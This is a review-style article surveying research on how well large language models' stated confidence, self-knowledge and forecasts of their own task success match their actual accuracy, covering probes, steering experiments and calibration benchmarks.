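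When a model uses the same two or three figures for nearly every answer, it is hard to tell its doubtful answers from its safe ones. Rounding alone does little harm, since a forecaster who says 85% instead of 87% loses almost no accuracy. Stated confidence still helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones in this study, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. A scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly better results for every model. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information about correctness.

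The confidence a model reports also depends on whether it answers in numbers or words. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in three formats, including a whole number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Confidence varied so much with the format that the paper advises against treating it as a stable property of a model.

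### Early evidence of usable signals

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models contain information about their own correctness. The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and most had no post-training. The team used the models' probabilities instead of asking them to state a percentage in words.

The researchers first tested the models on multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, the probability the largest model gave each letter was close to how often that option was right. Both accuracy and calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

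"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes a method for open questions. The model writes an answer, then is shown that answer and asked whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and therefore not very informative. With examples, answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Results improved further, especially for short answers, when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them, which in effect gave it some information about how well its answers agreed.

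The third signal, P(IK), is the probability that "I know", which the model estimates from the question before giving any answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it on questions that the model had answered 30 times each. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training examples gave that question a P(IK) of 20/30, or 67%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. The version trained only on trivia scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on programming tasks and 0.606 on completing stories. Its percentages were often badly calibrated outside trivia.

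Kadavath and colleagues also considered training the model to write its confidence as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. This brought no major gains in early experiments, so they kept using an extra output added to the model to give the confidence figure. Their results are therefore evidence that the model contains information about what it knows, but much weaker evidence that a confidence figure written in an assistant's reply reflects that information.

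P(IK), too, depends on more than stored knowledge. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. P(IK) should rise if it is meant to predict a correct answer, but the knowledge in the model's parameters was the same both times.

### When the model forms its confidence

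Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes, and later layers take these numbers as input. Researchers who have an open model's files can read the activations, alter them, and see how the output changes.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model forms its confidence rating. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated parts of the study on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a rating. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If those activations influence the rating, the model has assessed the answer before processing the request.

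One experiment used steering, which here meant adding or subtracting the average difference between activations from high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect.

Next they took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and transplanted them to the same position after a high-confidence answer to a different question. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The fall was larger than the change caused by control transplants between two high-confidence answers.

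In a third experiment, the researchers blocked the flow of information within the model. When they prevented the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. When they blocked the line break instead, up to 21% changed, but only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking it made no difference, perhaps because the information had already spread to the tokens in between.

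The experiments support the view that the model forms an assessment while answering, stores it just after the answer, and reads it out later. The assessment is also more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe this process of storing and later reading out an assessment as the main route to a rating in the cases they studied, but not necessarily the only one. In the main experiments, they told the model to rate its answer without reasoning about it first.

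A model has a better basis for saying it is "90% sure" of an answer than for inventing a parameter count, because it has the answer available to assess, while its parameter count is usually not in its input. The assessment may still be inaccurate.

### Accuracy and confidence as separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to study accuracy and stated confidence separately in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. A probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model stated. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

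A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Miao and Ungar compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model's activations contain information about its likely accuracy, but that the model fails to use this information when stating its confidence.

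The directions for accuracy and confidence are almost at right angles, but two directions picked at random would be too, because there are thousands of activations per token. Two probes can point in unrelated directions and still give related readings if the activations they use rise and fall together. The result therefore rules out a single shared direction for accuracy and confidence, but it does not show that confidence is independent of accuracy.

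Miao and Ungar also calculated the average difference in activations between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy, then compared the directions of these two differences. Their similarity depended on the wording of the task. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated how likely it was to answer correctly, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in one reply, so activations that went with higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy.

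Steering along the confidence direction confirmed that this direction affects the output. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45%. Steering one way lowered this to 18%, and steering the other way raised it to 86%. In this test, the model only rated the problems without solving them, and its parameters did not change.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues traced high confidence in wrong answers to particular components of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the true one, leaving everything else unchanged. They then selected the cases where confidence dropped sharply, which meant the model had been more confident in its own mistake than in the truth. They compared activations with and without the replacement to estimate how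 much each component contributed to the difference in confidence.

The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same for all three sets of questions. The 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, alone reproduced more than 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high figures over low ones. A check on the larger Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

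Replacing the output of ten components with average values reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.295 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. This shows that the components inflate confidence. But even an ECE near zero does not show that the corrected confidence figures are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

These three studies are compatible because a model can form its confidence early, as Kumaran and colleagues found, and still base it on poor evidence or inflate it before stating it. However, the last two studies tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and repeating such experiments on a closed model requires its developer's help.

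### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may track something else more closely than it tracks accuracy. Kumaran tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that it would later face a choice about the answer. It then saw its answer again and had to either show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

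Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Over 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probability, the two AUROCs did not differ reliably.

Even if confidence is purely an estimate of correctness, it could predict a model's choice to answer or withhold more accurately than it predicts correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%. Its confidence then predicts the choice perfectly, but it predicts correctness less well because some answers rated at 90% are wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran took the models that do not reason before answering and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness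 no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

The argument assumes that token probability captures most of the relationship between the model's confidence and correctness, and Kumaran has good evidence that it does for these models. A figure of 90% from such a model therefore partly indicates that the model will stick to its answer. When a user asks "Are you sure?", a firm yes may reflect the same tendency rather than a second check of the facts.

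### Whether a model knows more than an observer

A model can give a correct report about itself without any special access to its own workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a patient who reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them and concludes that they have a fever. Anyone else could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore reserves "introspection" for access to an internal state that is more reliable than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

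Its own test was about temperature in the other sense, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text.

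If a second model can predict equally well which questions the first will get right, the first has shown no privileged access to its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two models of 12 billion parameters trained on different text. They compared each model's average P(IK), the probability it gives that it knows the answer. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B answered correctly, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model therefore gave slightly higher probabilities on the questions that only it answered correctly. They then trained both models to predict both sets of results. B predicted its own results better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's results equally well.

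The best-known positive result is about models predicting their own behaviour, rather than whether their answers are correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of an output without producing it, such as the second character of the word they would use to continue a sentence. Without training, the models did poorly. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

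Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22%. That is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about itself. But the ability was narrow. Models could not predict the length of a long reply or the main character of a story they would write, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting when Llama would give in to a user's pressure.

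Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that such an advantage may come from differences between the two models. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very different model, but they matched the probabilities of a closely related model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, just as well. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no sign of privileged access.

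In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer questions from the MMLU test correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, and always predicting a right answer would have done about as well. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without training. A small model trained on the past results of eight different models made better predictions, which supports their view that a track record is more useful than self-knowledge.

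Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain how such a comparison could miss an advantage. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as each model read a question. On complete test sets, a probe on another model's activations usually predicted whether a model answered correctly as well as a probe on its own. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's results could largely be predicted from another's.

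They then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other answered wrongly. On factual questions, each model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting whether it was right, in all nine comparisons, but they had no advantage in mathematics. This fits the tasks, since models store different facts but may find the same problems hard. The selection also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign in them that the other model will answer correctly now implies that the model being predicted will answer wrongly. The 5% is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how much it would help with ordinary questions.

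| Study | What the model or probe predicted | Advantage over another model |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | properties of its own short outputs, after training | 13 to 17 points for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | its own probabilities for words and sentences, without training | none beyond that of a similar model |
| Xiao and colleagues | whether its answer is right | little or none |
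| Ashuach and colleagues | whether its answer is right, from activations | none in most full tests; about 5% for facts on which models differ |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating two tasks as one. A model only has to work out what it would write to predict its own output, but it also needs some indication of the truth to predict whether that output is right. For example, a model could correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and have no sign that the capital is Canberra. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction, so their result does not contradict that of Xiao and colleagues.

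Song and colleagues disagree with Binder and colleagues about what counts as evidence. Binder and colleagues did not use a near-copy of the model as the observer, so they cannot fully rule out similarity as the reason for the model's advantage over the observer, although the experiment with changed behaviour counts against this explanation. Song and colleagues did use a near-copy but did not train their models to report on themselves, so their result does not show whether training could produce the ability.

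Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. address the same question, and their results mostly agree on ordinary test sets, but they draw different conclusions. On balance, the evidence suggests that models have a small amount of private information about their factual recall, which researchers can find in activations. These studies did not show that an assistant uses this information when it states a percentage.

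### From one answer to everything a model knows

Each of these signals concerns a single question, but together they can support an estimate of the model's accuracy on a known set of questions. If a well-calibrated model's confidence averages 70% over 1,000 questions, about 700 of its answers should be right. The average could be 30% or 95% on a different set, so the average from one set does not show how much the model knows overall.

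A model can also have a high chance of being right without knowing the relevant fact. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a composite number, a product of smaller whole numbers, between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75% even if it did not know what a composite number is. Adding up such probabilities would count lucky guesses as knowledge.

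An assistant can generate a confidence percentage after any statement. For example, it could claim to know 1.2 billion facts and add that it is 90% sure, but nobody could score that 90% because there is no agreed count of facts to check the claim against.

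## How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers have used answer keys to check three kinds of claim by models: confidence in a single answer (such as "90% sure"), a range for an unknown quantity, and a forecast of the model's own success at a set of tasks. Models were overconfident in most of these tests. The degree of overconfidence depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions, and models were often underconfident on easy ones.

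### Confidence in a single answer

Xiong, Hu and colleagues did much of the early work on closed models in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). They tried several prompts, such as asking for a confidence figure at each step of the reasoning, or for several best guesses with a figure for each. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that stated confidence was often too high, but calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

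Their own benchmark, ConfidenceBench, tests newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the answers do not get into training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over;
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer;
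- word lookups, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel;
- questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

The researchers asked each model to choose one of four options and state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and told it that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused, the researchers substituted a random answer with 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would have given an unfair advantage to models that refuse the hardest questions.

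The table shows a selection of the 15 models tested, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. The last column is the Brier score a model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Lower scores are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
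| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

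Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence figures were more informative about which answers were right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time:

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875

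Five of the 15 models scored worse than this. The comparison is harsh, because someone who is nearly always wrong and knows it gets a good Brier score without knowing anything about the subject. The last column of the table gives a fairer standard, the score from stating the same confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, and the other 12 did better.

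Flash-Lite is newer than several models that beat it, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Nearly all the confidence figures it gave were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher confidence. Within each family and generation, the larger model scored better. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort (lower is better). At high effort it was 0.121, which differs from the standard score by less than the variation between runs.

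The best models were underconfident on the questions nobody could answer. They usually stated 25%, the figure for a random guess, but were right considerably more often. A sensible guess can beat chance because, for example, some colours are more common for a kiosk than others.

The human result is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's scores on the four kinds of question (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66% instead of the reported 70.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

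### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

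These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US government life tables. It ranges from very low, for a guess within 1 year about someone aged 25, to very high, for a guess within 20 years about a man aged 80.

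| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

From the hardest level to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 points and the stated confidence by only 46.

All the models guessed ages about equally well, and most came within four points of the best possible average, 56.8%. But their confidence changed with difficulty in very different ways, which the averages do not show. Michael and colleagues measured this with a coefficient, the number of points overconfidence grows for each added point of difficulty. It is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and about 1 if confidence does not change.

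| Model | Actual probability | Stated confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence whether the allowed error was one year or twenty. The last four models in the table reason before they answer, and their stated confidence tracked the difficulty much more closely. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 across all five reasoning models and 0.48 across the other six. The life tables are public, so some of these models may have learned them in training, and models that do well on lifespans may not do as well on other subjects.

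### How much of the effect is statistical

A hard-easy effect can appear even if a model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of the 50 easy ones and a 50% chance on each of the 50 hard ones, but cannot tell which are which. If it states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70 right, its overall calibration is perfect. A researcher who scores the two groups separately will still find it 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. These gaps arise because the model lacks information about difficulty, not because it tends to overrate or underrate itself.

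Classifying questions as hard or easy by the model's own results makes it look more overconfident on the hard ones than it is. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and knows it, it will still get about three wrong. A researcher who calls those three the hard questions will find 70% confidence and 0% accuracy on them, a gap of 70 percentage points due entirely to chance. Michael and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, regression to the mean, the simplest one for the effect in people. On this account, confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does because it is a noisy signal of accuracy.

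LifeEval rules out part of this explanation. The question states the difficulty, so the model has the information it needs, and the actual probability comes from a table instead of a small sample of right and wrong answers. Noise could still contribute at the ends of the scale. When the true probability is 9.6%, an estimate can be at most 9.6 points too low but as much as 90.4 points too high, so random errors raise the average, while near 92% they lower it. But the effect nearly vanished in DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions, so the design does not make it unavoidable. In the models that showed it strongly, most of it seems to be a failure to use the difficulty stated in the question.

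Regression to the mean also cannot by itself explain the average overconfidence of nine points. If a model's stated confidence merely stayed too close to its true average accuracy, its overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones would cancel out. They do not cancel out if its stated confidence stays close to a higher level, such as 85%, that suits easier questions than those in the test. A researcher can therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions, and a statement such as "language models are overconfident by nine points" holds only for a particular mix of questions.

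People show the effect too, but perhaps less strongly. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B with patterns known from psychology and found it less sensitive to difficulty than people's confidence. When the prompt told the models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, their confidence shifted in line with stereotypes while their accuracy stayed the same.

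### Ranges for a quantity

A range such as "between 100 and 200, with 90% confidence" can fail by missing the truth or by being uselessly wide. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines the two faults in one number. For a range from L to U that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the truth to the range

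The distance is zero if the truth lies inside. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses costs 20 points. Suppose the true value is 230:

| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 20 × 30 = 600 | 700 |
| 50 to 250 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A lower score is better, so the range from 50 to 250 scores best. The range from 0 to 1,000 also contains the truth, but it scores worse than the narrow range that missed it.

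The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% range, means that stating an honest range gives the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth lies beyond the new end, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same holds for lowering the lower end. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side, which gives exactly 90% confidence.

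Epstein and colleagues used this score in FermiEval, a test built from 1,000 estimation questions from a US school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the models had to give the ends of their ranges as whole powers of ten. The researchers tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

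Language models' 99% confidence ranges contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

Newer models are also overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality, pay and jobs, and to give a 95% range for each. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the true values from survey data, choosing statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and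 Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%.

A range given in whole powers of ten is so coarse that it can easily contain the answer, whereas a survey percentage can fall just outside a range of a few points. The difference between the two studies therefore does not show that models got worse. Within Hobor and colleagues' study, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

At higher reasoning effort, the ranges became wider relative to the estimates but did not contain the truth significantly more often. More reasoning did improve some estimates. GPT-5.2's median error, for example, fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort. In a small additional experiment, access to web search made estimates worse overall, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

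### Whether models neglect the tails

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. Suppose a model has, in effect, a sensible probability distribution for the number of pennies, with thin tails at both ends for very low and very high values. Each time someone asks, the model uses only a slice of that distribution, which contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and treats the slice as if it were everything. It then gives the middle 99% of the slice. The share of the whole distribution that the range covers is

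coverage = (1 − α) × β

If β is 0.65, this formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% for ranges at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. The formula accounts for both the low coverage and how little it rises with the requested confidence.

A simpler explanation fits these three numbers just as well. The model may give roughly the same range whatever percentage the prompt contains, because it does not connect "95%" or "99%" with a particular width. Epstein and colleagues describe their theory as an assumption, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations. Under the theory, the slice moves at random between queries, so a researcher could test it by asking the same question many times, collecting the lower and upper ends, and reconstructing the full distribution from how they vary. If a model gave nearly the same wrong range every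 time, that would be evidence against the theory.

Some evidence suggests that the model has information about the tails that it leaves out of its stated ranges. GPT-4o-mini's developer lets users see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. When the researchers built ranges from these probabilities instead of asking the model for ranges, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The stated ranges were therefore narrower than the model's own spread of probability over possible answers. However, even 90% is well short of 99%, and for ranges at 90% confidence the interval score got worse because the gain in coverage did not make up for the extra width.

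Neglected tails also don't explain every miss. On the American health survey in Hobor and colleagues' study, the models' median estimate of a percentage was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%. A range around 18% misses 40% mainly because it is in the wrong place, and restoring the tails would help only if they were very long.

Both groups of researchers could correct the coverage without knowing why it was off, using a method called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers, measured how far each answer lay outside the model's range, and found the margin that would have covered the required share of answers. They then widened every new range by that margin at both ends. For ranges at 99% confidence, this brought coverage close to the target and cut the average interval score from 293 to 119. The method works only if the new questions resemble the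 ones used to set the margin, and someone who asks an assistant for a single range has no such set of questions.

### Forecasts of the model's own success

A model can also estimate its chance of success before attempting a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python programming tasks. The prompt asked each model to state how likely it was to succeed, told it not to solve the task, and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making these predictions. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting.

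Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models could learn from their failures. Each model received nine offers of work in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. If its chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is

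p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

so accepting pays only if p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing in the long run, while a model that recognised the feasible tasks perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many offers and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half of its offers and began to earn money. It had become more cautious but no better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, although each model had its failures in the conversation and was told that failing an accepted job was a sign of overconfidence. The models' decisions were close to rational given their forecasts, so the losses came from the forecasts.

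Later studies covered newer models and longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult programming tasks, each requiring changes to several files. After each attempt, a second copy of the model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected forecasts before work began on two sets of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The table's forecasts for that study are the success rates plus the overestimates it reports.

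| Model | Tasks | Forecast made | Actual success | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | programming | after | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | programming | after | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | programming | after | 27% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | terminal, easier set | before | 73% | 86% |
| GLM-5.2 | terminal, harder set | before | 62% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | terminal, easier set | before | 42% | 80% |
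| Qwen3.5-9B | terminal, harder set | before | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate the least, partly because it succeeded more often. It succeeded 73% of the time, so it could overestimate by at most 27 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time, could overestimate by as much as 78.

The terminal forecasts fell as tasks got harder, unlike the confidence of the LifeEval models, which hardly moved. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points from the easier set to the harder one, and its average forecast fell by about 17. Its main fault was that its average forecast was already about 40 points too high on the easier set. Even forecasts that are reasonable on average can be far off for a single task. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task about an authentication system, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of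 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Whether seeing the work helps

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models' forecasts before attempting a task separated successes from failures slightly better than their reviews afterwards, even though the models could inspect the finished work when reviewing it. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly separate successes from failures.

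The researchers suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing a solution, because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy but incorrect solution, it raised its estimate to 82%.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad work, so the instruction made it less confident but no better at telling the two apart. Statistically correcting the original estimates reduced miscalibration more, to an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. The other two models lowered their estimates more for work that later failed, which suggests a real improvement, although this difference was not significant either.

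Studies have found conflicting results on how models' forecasts of their own success change during a task. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new forecast after every step of 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The studies used different models and tasks, and in the second a separate copy of the model judged the unfinished work, so any of these differences may explain the conflict. The change in confidence was not a good guide to success in either study. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate fell by an average of 46 percentage points on tasks it went on to complete and 38 points on those it failed.

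### Ratings of effort and ability

There may be better things to ask a model for than a percentage. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including mathematics, translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as how much effort the task took, its ability to do the task and how pleasant the task was.

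Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did, while ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem were of little use. On the standard tasks, the AUROC of each model's best rating was higher than that of confidence by an average of 10.1 points (on a scale of 100) for commercial models and 8.4 points for open ones. These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison is between the best of seven ratings, chosen after the results were known, and a single fixed one. But effort also contributed most when the researchers added ratings one at a time to a prediction based on confidence, a test that does not depend on choosing the best rating afterwards.

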